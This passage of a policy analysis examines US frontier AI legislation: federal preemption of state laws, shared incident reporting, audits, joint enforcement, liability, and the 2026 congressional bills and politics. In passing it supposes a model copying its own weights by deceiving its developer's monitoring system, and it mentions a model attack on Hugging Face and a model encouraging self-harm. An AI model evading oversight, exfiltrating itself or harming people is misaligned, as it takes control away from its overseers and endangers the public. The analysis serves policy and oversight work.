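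These are good answers to the fear that the federal rules would soon become outdated, but they do not fully answer Bullock. The department could improve the duties in the act but probably could not create a new kind of duty, such as an emergency shutdown, and attorneys general could enforce only what Congress had written.

### When preemption starts and ends

A sunset clause sets the date on which a law expires. The sponsors argue that a three-year sunset would force Congress to stay involved as courts interpret the act and the technology changes. In November 2025, Bullock warned that even three years might be too long for AI, since ChatGPT had been public for less time than that. He suggested two years might be short enough.

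A shorter period would give Congress less evidence to judge. Under the draft, audits would begin within a year of enactment and continue every six months. If the first came at the end of that year, a three-year period would allow about five rounds of audits, while a two-year period would allow about three. Companies might also be reluctant to redesign their safety programs around a federal law that could expire so soon.

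Some federal protection would expire along with the draft's preemption. Roll Call reported that CAISI, which would license the auditors, would also lose its authorities three years after enactment. State laws would presumably become enforceable again, because preemption makes a state law ineffective without repealing it. Developers would then have to follow state rules again just as federal oversight weakened. This could push Congress to renew the whole package, but it might instead extend only the preemption, as it repeatedly extended its ban on internet access taxes.

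Congress would need to choose the start date with similar care. If preemption began on the day the president signed the act, developers could stop following state rules while federal officials were still writing theirs. Congress could instead preempt each state duty only when its federal replacement takes effect, and let the state duty return if the federal one lapses. This would complicate the law, but it would prevent gaps in protection before the federal duty takes effect and after it lapses.

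### Common drafting errors

- **The trigger phrase has no settled meaning.** No earlier preemption statute uses it, and the bill doesn't define it.
- **The clause mixes up models and products.** Its supporters disagree about whether it covers a hiring tool or chatbot built on another company's model.
- **Preemption reaches further than the federal duties.** A small company would be free of a state duty but too small to have the federal one.
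- **The summary promises more than the text.** A reassuring word such as "federalize" appears in the heading or the sponsors' documents but has no separate effect in the clause.
- **The exception for general laws is too vague.** Nobody can tell whether it protects a discrimination law that a state has amended to require audits of AI.
- **The test counts only costs.** It asks how much a state law burdens AI and never asks what the law prevents.
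- **The dates don't match.** State duties end when the president signs the bill, but companies must wait for an agency's rules before the federal duties apply.
- **The clause blocks laws on problems Congress has not considered.** A state could not respond to a new danger even though no federal rule deals with it.

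## Making the two layers work together

If Congress leaves some state AI laws in force, frontier developers will have to answer to both federal and state officials. Rules that connect the two layers can spare the companies duplicate work and let each group of officials use what the other has learned. The three state laws on frontier models and the bills before Congress already contain several such rules, but these do not yet fit together.

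### Shared definitions

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California, New York and Illinois follow the same template and share the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue for a "large" developer.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large developer differently, as one that has earned more than $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A startup with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending over that period would count as large under the bill but not under the state laws. The reverse is true of a company that earned $600 million last year but spent $800 million over three years. The federal test fits the danger better, because a well-funded startup can build a powerful model before it sells much.

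Whatever the test, someone has to keep it current. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year and follow federal definitions where they fit the law's purpose, but only the legislature can change the text. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for this and argues that federal agencies should have the power to set standards. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds by regulation, which would keep ordinary models outside the Act as computing gets cheaper. The official could not lower them, even if a new training method let a small company build a dangerous model with less computing power.

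A state could instead adopt the federal definition along with any later changes to it. Companies would then have one test to apply, but the state would also adopt any federal mistakes. Some state constitutions also forbid legislatures from adopting federal changes in advance. It would be safer to require a state agency to adopt each federal update by a deadline unless it publishes a reason not to.

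### One incident report for several governments

SB 53 already lets a federal report take the place of a state one. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law's formal title, this works as follows:

1. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is about as strict as California's, or stricter.
2. A developer tells the office that it intends to follow the federal rule instead.
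3. The developer then satisfies California's reporting duty by obeying the federal rule, even if that rule doesn't send the report to California.
4. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law.
5. If the federal rule no longer qualifies, the office must withdraw the designation, and the state duty returns.

New York's law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adds the condition that the developer send the state a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal officials. This is almost no extra work for the company, and New York doesn't have to rely on federal officials to pass on the information.

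The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further and lets a developer satisfy the whole state law by following a federal one, but only if the federal law requires equivalent outside audits.

The federal proposals would probably not qualify in all three states. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft, gives developers 15 days to report, as California does, but New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed a separate bill with a seven-day reporting limit, according to AllMind AI's *US lawmaker introduces bill to require AI companies to report critical incidents*. A federal limit of 72 hours would remove this obstacle. Developers may not know much after three days, but all three states let them correct a report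 later.

Equivalence gives companies less certainty than preemption, because a state can refuse to accept the federal rule or stop accepting it. But it also lets the state keep its own working rule in case the federal one disappears.

### Stolen model weights, hour by hour

Suppose that in March 2028 a large developer discovers that someone has copied the weights of its newest model. All three state laws are in force, and Congress has passed nothing.

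None of the three laws requires the developer to report the theft, because each covers stolen weights only if death or bodily injury results. A state might still learn of it if the company's safety framework promises to notify officials, since the company must keep that promise. The developer could also have to report if the model had copied its own weights by deceiving the company's monitoring system, because the laws cover some deception even when nobody is hurt.

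Now suppose that 48 hours later the developer learns that the thieves have used the model to attack a hospital's computers, that a patient has died, and that more attacks are likely. The deadlines would run as follows, counting from the discovery of the theft:

| Hour | Due under the three state laws | Due under a duty like the draft act's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing yet, but the 15-day period begins |
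| 24 | Nothing | Report to law enforcement, if the theft already posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| 72 | Warning to the police or another suitable authority | Report to law enforcement, if the danger became clear only at hour 48 |
| 120 | Reports to New York's Department of Financial Services and to Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | Nothing |
| 360 | Nothing | Report to CAISI |
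| 408 | Report to California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |

The federal duty's main benefit is that it covers the theft itself. But it would also add a fifth office to the four state offices that must receive a full report, and CAISI might not hear of the theft until nearly two weeks after the patient's death.

With a single shared report, the developer would file one short alert within 24 hours of discovering the theft and a fuller account within 72. A secure federal website would send the alert and the full account to CAISI and the state offices at once. Officials would know about the theft a day before the developer learned of the death, perhaps early enough to warn likely targets. California would have the full account two weeks sooner, at hour 72 instead of hour 408.

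A shared website would also be an attractive target for spies and criminals, so the first alert should include what the thieves took and who may be in danger, but leave out details that would help someone repeat the theft.

### Audits that both levels accept

A developer could satisfy federal and Illinois law with one audit if the auditor checked everything either law requires. The simplest arrangement would be for CAISI to license the auditors and Illinois to accept their work. An Illinois official could add questions the federal audit left out.

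California is also preparing to credential auditors, so the federal government could accept state licenses instead. This would be quicker if Congress did not act, but auditors might then apply wherever the standards were lowest. Either level of government should be able to stop relying on an auditor it finds careless, even if the other issued the license.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need a licensed auditor to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Other large developers would hire their own auditors to check whether they had followed their safety frameworks, much as Illinois requires.

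The bill gives licensed auditors a reason to be strict. An auditor could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

A joint system also needs a deadline for fixing the problems auditors find and an official who can enforce it. Bullock pointed out that the June draft is unclear about what happens to a developer whose safeguards fail an audit. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that CAISI could order an extra audit after a critical incident, such as the theft of weights, but a second audit would achieve little if the developer could ignore its findings too.

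### State attorneys general and federal rules

Congress can let state attorneys general enforce federal law in court, as it has done for health privacy since 2009. The June draft would do the same for frontier models. Attorneys general who opted in would receive developers' incident reports and could sue for penalties or a court order. They would normally have to notify the US attorney general before suing, and the federal government could join the case.

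This would make enforcement less dependent on one administration's priorities. Critics can reasonably worry that fifty attorneys general, many of them planning to run for higher office, would interpret the same federal duty differently. The federal government's right to join a case and appeal would help keep interpretations consistent.

The draft prevents some duplicate lawsuits. A state could not sue a developer over a violation that was already part of a federal lawsuit. If the state had sued first, its case would pause and could resume if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. But an administration that wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and let it drag on. Congress could prevent this by letting the state continue after a fixed period, such as a year. The draft also has no rule for two states that sue over the same violation.

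Penalties could add up if state reporting duties stayed in force. The draft counts each day of a violation separately, so a developer that reported ten days late could owe up to $10 million. California and New York could each seek up to $1 million more for a first violation of their own laws. SB 53's equivalence rule doesn't solve this, because a developer that misses the federal deadline also breaks state law. Congress and the states could agree to subtract what a company has already paid for the same lapse from any further penalty.

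### Injury suits and compliance with federal standards

When an injured person sues in a state court, the developer may answer that it met every federal standard. Lawmakers have three main options for how much this should count:

- **Evidence.** The jury considers compliance along with everything else. This is the usual rule in negligence cases.
- **A presumption.** The court presumes that the company is not liable, but the injured person can show otherwise. Texas does this for products that meet mandatory federal safety standards. The standard must cover the risk that caused the injury, and the injured person can defeat the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the company withheld information from the government.
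- **A complete defense.** The company wins if it complied. From 1996 to 2024, Michigan gave most makers of federally approved drugs this protection.

A complete defense gives developers certainty and a strong reason to submit to audits. It also spares them from juries that second-guess technical experts. But it works well only if the standard is demanding and current, and federal standards for frontier models do not yet exist. If Congress set a weak one, injured people would have to cover their own losses.

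A presumption like the one in Texas is a better compromise for AI. Suppose a federal auditor finds that a model gives no useful help with biological weapons, and the same model later encourages a teenager to self-harm. The audit should carry no weight in the family's lawsuit, because it tested for a different danger. It should count for more if someone sues over a biological attack, unless the developer hid a failed test. While audits are new, courts could treat them simply as evidence, as California's SB 813 does.

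New York separates the duty to report from the right to compensation. Private parties cannot sue a developer for violating the RAISE Act, but the act leaves other remedies in place, so a person injured by a model can still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

### Giving states access to sensitive findings

A state can't protect a water system from a danger it doesn't know about, but every extra copy of a sensitive finding increases the risk of a leak.

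Federal officials could share more detail with some state officials than with others. If CAISI found that a model could break into a certain type of pump controller, state water officials would need to know which controller was at risk and how to protect it, but they would not need the attack instructions. The Department of Homeland Security already sponsors security clearances for some state officials. A few officials with clearances could read the full finding and check that the warning to water officials left out nothing important.

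State public records laws could also expose federal reports. New York exempts incident reports from disclosure, but an attorney general in another state might have to release them on request. Congress could require states to protect the reports as a condition of receiving them.

### Waivers and agreements for capable states

Congress could set one national rule and still let a capable state do more. A waiver like California's for car emissions would suit a requirement such as independent testing before release, while agreements like those for radioactive materials would suit local inspections.

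Either arrangement could change with each new president, as California's emissions waivers have done. To reduce that risk, Congress could write the criteria into the statute, give officials a deadline for each decision, and set a fixed term for each permission, perhaps five years. Officials could end a permission early only if the state stopped meeting the criteria. Congress could still repeal the arrangement.

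### Model laws and compacts

States can also coordinate without Congress. Illinois copied much of its law from California and New York, and the Springfield Business Journal described the signing as part of a push for a "state-driven national framework." Copying is quick, but legislators tend to make changes, so the states have ended up with different reporting deadlines. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill, defines critical harm by the death or serious injury of 100 people, while the enacted Illinois law uses more than 50.

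A model law gives every legislature the same text to start from. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a body of state regulators, published a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and about half the states adopted it within two years. A similar group could write common definitions and a single reporting form for frontier models. Companies would face fewer differences between state rules, although no state would have to adopt the text or keep it unchanged.

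An interstate compact is a contract between states, so it binds its members. Members could share a technical office, which would help states that can't hire their own AI specialists. Under the Constitution, a compact needs Congress's consent if it increases the states' power at the expense of the federal government's. An agreement to share staff and forms probably wouldn't need consent, but a joint system for licensing frontier models might.

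The insurance industry also shows the limits of compacts. More than forty states belong to one that lets a company file a life insurance policy once and sell it in every member state. The compact's rules allowed insurers to refuse payment for a suicide within two years of the policy's start, but a Colorado statute limited that period to one year. In 2020 Colorado's supreme court held that the compact's commission could not override the statute without Congress's approval. An AI compact could face the same problem if its rules contradicted a member state's laws.

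### Signs of failure

Each of these connections can exist on paper and still not work. Officials could watch for the following signs:

| Connection | How it fails | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | One level updates its test and the other doesn't | A developer of a dangerous model falls under only one law, or neither |
| Incident reports | Nobody reads them | Officials ask no follow-up questions and issue no warnings |
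| Accepted audits | Both levels trust the same lenient auditor | Audits never find a serious fault, or find the same one every year |
| Joint enforcement | Each level waits for the other, or both punish the same fault | Complaints sit for months with no investigator, or one late report brings two full fines |
| Compliance defense | An old or narrow standard protects a careless company | Courts dismiss claims about dangers that nobody tested for |
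| Sensitive findings | Federal officials keep them to themselves | State officials learn of a danger from the news |
| Waivers and agreements | Permission depends on who is president | Developers put off compliance until after an election |
| Model laws and compacts | Members change the common text | Companies need a different form for each state again |

Unread reports are already a concern in California. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what will happen after reports reach the Office of Emergency Services. The office's first annual summary, due on January 1, 2027, would be more useful if it also described what officials did about each kind of incident. Reading the reports well requires skilled staff. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its AI office, so the office will depend less on the state's general funds.

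To stop each level from waiting for the other, the law could put CAISI in charge of the first response and give it ten days to say whether it will investigate. If CAISI declined or did not answer, a state could go ahead. A state should not have to wait those ten days before warning people in danger.

A gap in reporting duties can open if one level of government withdraws. Suppose California accepts federal reports, and the federal duty then expires after three years, as it would under the June draft. SB 53 requires the emergency office to restore the state duty, but the office first has to revoke its own regulation. California could avoid this gap by writing the regulation to end automatically on the day the federal duty does. The office would also need to keep its own reporting system working, because developers might have to start using it the next day.

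## Judging the bills before Congress and their chances

Many of the rules that could connect federal and state regulation would need a federal statute, and three bills before Congress in December 2026 could provide one. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah.

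Hashim and colleagues explained that all three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New Commerce Department regulator | New Commerce Department regulator | Commerce Department, with CAISI setting some of the rules |
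| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block a release | Yes | Yes, since every advanced model needs approval first | Yes, by the commerce secretary |
| Binding federal safety standards | None | Whatever the license requires | Yes, set by government |
| Liability | In the July version, fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | None reported | Fines, and liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties |
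| Start date | In the July version, main regulations due within 180 days | None reported | Emergency orders almost immediately, most other measures after 18 months |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

### Who would test the models

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. This would close a gap in the administration's voluntary system, which lets a developer use a model internally for months before officials see it.

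The SAFE approach would also need the most government staff. If officials placed ten evaluators in each of six companies, at $300,000 a year per evaluator, the total would be $18 million a year, almost twice the budget of CAISI, the department's current testing center. Finding qualified evaluators may be even harder than funding them.

FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on private auditors instead, which raises Bullock's concern that auditors will be lenient if developers choose and pay them. The July text of FRONTIER (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) has some protections. The auditor of a "very large" developer would have to send each assessment to the regulator and the company at the same time, so the company could not hold back a bad one. The auditor would also have to describe any limits on its access. Such a rule would have been useful when OpenAI restricted the outside investigation of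 its models' attack on Hugging Face.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether these auditors were independent of the industry, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But developers would still choose among the licensed auditors, so a lenient one could attract more clients.

The July version also gave auditors a weak test. They would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that would add $5 billion to the economy and had a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster could pass, because the expected loss would be $1 billion. Many people would consider that chance of disaster far too high. Under SAFE, the government would set the safety standards, and the public could at least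 argue about them before an auditor or evaluator applied them.

### Stopping a dangerous model

A license puts the burden on the developer, while an emergency order puts it on the government. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so officials could stop a dangerous model before the public used it. They could also delay a safe one by failing to decide, unless the statute set a deadline.

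The July version of FRONTIER instead let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

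These orders would have been the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would have given a company in Anthropic's position much better protection than export control law gave it over Fable 5. Officials could still have used export controls by citing a different reason, such as the danger of foreign governments obtaining the technology.

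SAFE would go further than the other two bills by giving CAISI some control over the pace of AI development. CAISI could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Congress is better placed than California to impose such a limit, since a company could avoid a state's rule by moving the research elsewhere. But this would be a very broad power for a small agency, and developers would reasonably want Congress to specify when the agency could use it.

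SAFE's main weakness is the long delay before most of its measures apply. If President Trump signed it on July 1, 2027, they would not apply until January 2029. His successor would take office a few weeks later and could decide how seriously to enforce them.

### What the bills leave to the states

Because the bills do not override stronger state laws, California could keep SB 53, Illinois could begin its audits in 2028, and either state could pass stricter rules later. States would also keep their laws on uses of AI, such as chatbots and hiring. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) called the SAFE outline "a floor – not a ceiling." Maloy said it would let Utah and other states write their own safeguards.

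Leaving out a preemption clause does not fully protect state laws, because courts can find preemption by implication. Suppose federal officials approved a model under MONITOR and California then barred its release. The developer could argue that California was obstructing a decision that Congress had given to the Commerce Department. Each bill should therefore include a savings clause stating that federal approval is only a minimum requirement.

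The July version of FRONTIER had several rules that would help connect the two levels of government:

- As in the June draft, state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and help enforce the law.
- Developers would report critical incidents within 72 hours, the same limit as in New York and Illinois. The June draft had allowed 15 days.
- The theft of model weights would count as a critical incident even if nobody was hurt, unlike under the three state laws.
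- Large developers would tell the federal regulator who owned them, much as New York and Illinois require.

But the sponsors wrote these rules for a bill that would also have replaced the states' duties, so the bill didn't need to reconcile a federal audit with the one Illinois requires. A revised bill that leaves the Illinois law in force would need a rule for reconciling the two. Without one, a large developer could pay for two annual audits of the same safety framework. The equivalence rule in the Illinois law would prevent this only if the federal audits qualified.

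The SAFE announcement promises incident reporting but does not mention one report that would serve both the federal government and the states, or a way for states to learn what the evaluators inside companies find. Under MONITOR, states would also need to know why officials had refused a license or attached conditions to it.

All three bills also give great power to the Commerce Department, which may soon face a House investigation. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Democratic speaker of the House, promising to investigate "corrupt abuse of power" by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the department over matters involving the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the secretary would have appointed the official in charge of frontier AI. Senate confirmation would give Congress some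 say in the choice, and state laws would be a backup if the department favored particular companies.

### The versions that would have overridden state law

Two proposals from earlier in 2026 did include preemption. The July version of FRONTIER was narrower than the June draft it came from, the Great American AI Act. Its Section 9 would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States would have kept generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, rules on deployers and users, and rules on their own use of AI.

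The clause covered "new" state laws but gave no date, which left it unclear whether it would preempt existing ones. Trahan's office wrote that the clause was aimed at statutes like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law, all of which would predate the federal act. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation that supported the bill, said the bill would take precedence over *new* state laws. If "new" meant laws passed after the federal act, California could keep SB 53, but Michigan could not copy it. If it meant any duty beyond the federal ones, all three existing laws could be preempted.

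In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still objected to the bill's preemption and to its lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The lack of a reporting channel would matter even in a bill without preemption, since employees may be the first to learn that a company has misled its auditor.

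The Senate draft that became public in September offered a bigger exchange. According to Stan, it would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also overridden state AI laws. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Such a duty could cover dangers that a list of specific duties misses, but companies often wouldn't know which steps were reasonable until a court ruled.

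The December bills omit preemption, which is a real change, but this does not prove that Congress has given up on it. Two of the three bills have no Republican sponsor. Obernolte, who co-wrote the preemption clauses of June and July, is not a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, though Hashim and colleagues reported that Trahan was still talking to him.

### Preemption's record in Congress

The 2025 moratorium came closer to becoming law than its defeat suggests. The House passed it in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, so one changed vote could have defeated it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the provision and would have voted no because of it.

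Republican leaders put the moratorium in a budget bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But the Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions without a real budgetary purpose out of such bills. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband money. This may have helped it comply with the rule, but it also gave rural states a reason to object. On July 1 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

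House Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. President Trump supported this, but members of both parties objected, and the leaders gave up in early December. The defense bill passed with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trump turned to his executive order against state AI laws instead.

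The Great American AI Act was the first of these attempts to pair preemption with substantial duties for frontier developers. It also met resistance from both sides. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner. ArcaMax reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's bipartisanship and its focus on catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption of state law. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

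The July bill responded to some of this criticism and attracted three sponsors from each party. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Trahan published a summary of her revised version on November 19.

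These failures show that preemption without federal duties is very unpopular in Congress, at least when members vote on it separately. They are weaker evidence about preemption combined with strong federal rules, because neither chamber appears to have voted on that.

### What the November elections changed

Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026 and will take over when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. Any current bill that has not passed by then will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

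In a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, the Office of Sen. Hickenlooper (2026) estimated that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so even then Democrats would need four Republican votes to pass a federal floor. Supporters of preemption would need 16 Democratic votes, even if all 44 Republicans backed their bill.

President Trump could veto either bill, and his March 2026 framework asked Congress to preempt state laws. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so at least 11 Republicans would have to join the Senate's 56 Democrats. The elections therefore gave Democrats enough votes to block preemption but not to pass a federal floor by themselves.

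Senate Democrats have started to argue about what to do first. Hickenlooper of Colorado asked for an AI plan from the first day and a special committee. He also suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without people, which would go further than the limits CAISI could set under SAFE. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership, responded with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation, developer liability and a joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The December bills already include independent evaluation and liability, so either leader would have something to bring to a vote.

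A new committee could help members learn about AI, but it could also use up time. Schumer held a series of mostly private meetings on AI in 2023, and no general AI statute followed. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) called this secrecy a "consequential mistake" in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. Existing committees will also want a say. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own six principles in October for addressing catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

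### Voters, companies and campaign money

Hickok and Rotenberg cited an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. This result is hard to interpret because the wording combines the two issues, so a voter angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills would count alongside one who feared a cyberattack. Hickenlooper's letter mentions both kinds of worry.

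A separate poll for Transformer, the newsletter that Hashim and colleagues write, found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down. Neither result shows whether voters would rather have federal rules, state rules or both, so a member of Congress could cite them to support any of the three December bills, or strict federal rules that preempt state law.

The large AI companies mostly say they want federal regulation, but they have taken different positions on the states:

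- **OpenAI** asked the White House for relief from state AI rules in March 2025 and lobbied against SB 53. It later supported the Illinois law, and in August 2026 it asked California to make SB 53 stricter.
- **Anthropic** opposed the ten-year moratorium in 2025 while asking for a federal transparency standard. It supported both SB 53 and the Illinois law.
- **Google** asked for federal preemption of state rules on frontier models in March 2025. CCIA, a trade group that lobbies for it, still argues that inconsistent state rules raise costs.
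- **Meta** also has CCIA as a lobbyist, and it has spent its own money on state elections.
- **Andreessen Horowitz** wants Congress to govern how developers build models and states to punish harmful uses.

Schiff wrote in September that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Their requests should make a federal law easier to pass, but a company can sincerely want federal rules and still hope they will replace state ones. A company's response to a bill that leaves state laws in force is a better test of what it will accept than its general calls for regulation.

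The industry has also put a lot of money into politics. Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend without limit, campaigns for a single national standard. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, and its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own committee for state races a month later. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

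This spending did not make Congress friendlier to preemption, though it may have changed individual races. It could matter more in future, because Hashim and colleagues expect AI money in the 2028 elections to far exceed what groups spent in 2026, and members who plan to run again will know that when they vote.

### The bargain that could pass

The case for preemption becomes stronger as the federal rules become stricter. If federal evaluators tested every frontier model from inside the company and could block its release, an extra audit in Illinois might find little they had missed, and the company would still have to pay for it. Strict federal rules would also protect people in the many states that have no frontier law.

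They have already shown some of what they would give in return. The September Senate draft included a duty of care and the power to block models in exchange for broad preemption. The July House bill had a much narrower preemption clause, which Policy Gradients presented as an answer to the fears the June draft had raised. On the other side, Bullock expected most safety advocates to accept preemption that displaced only the state duties Congress had replaced.

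A compromise could combine SAFE's duties with a clause of that kind. Developers would get one federal audit and one incident report in place of the state versions, while states could still act on dangers Congress had not addressed. Each state duty would need to stay in force until its federal replacement took effect, because of SAFE's 18-month delay.

Democrats may see little reason to make this trade after winning both chambers, and groups such as ARI would probably urge them to refuse it. But they cannot pass a floor over a Senate filibuster without Republican votes. Maloy's support for SAFE and Roy's opposition to preemption suggest that some Republicans would vote for federal rules without asking for preemption in return, although both serve in the House.

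If the two sides can't agree, Congress could pass narrower bills and leave the argument over state law for later. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Another measure would have the FTC enforce disclosure duties for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026).

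Congress could add either a narrow bill or a compromise to the next defense bill. It has passed a defense bill every year for more than six decades, and when President Trump vetoed one in December 2020, both chambers overrode him.
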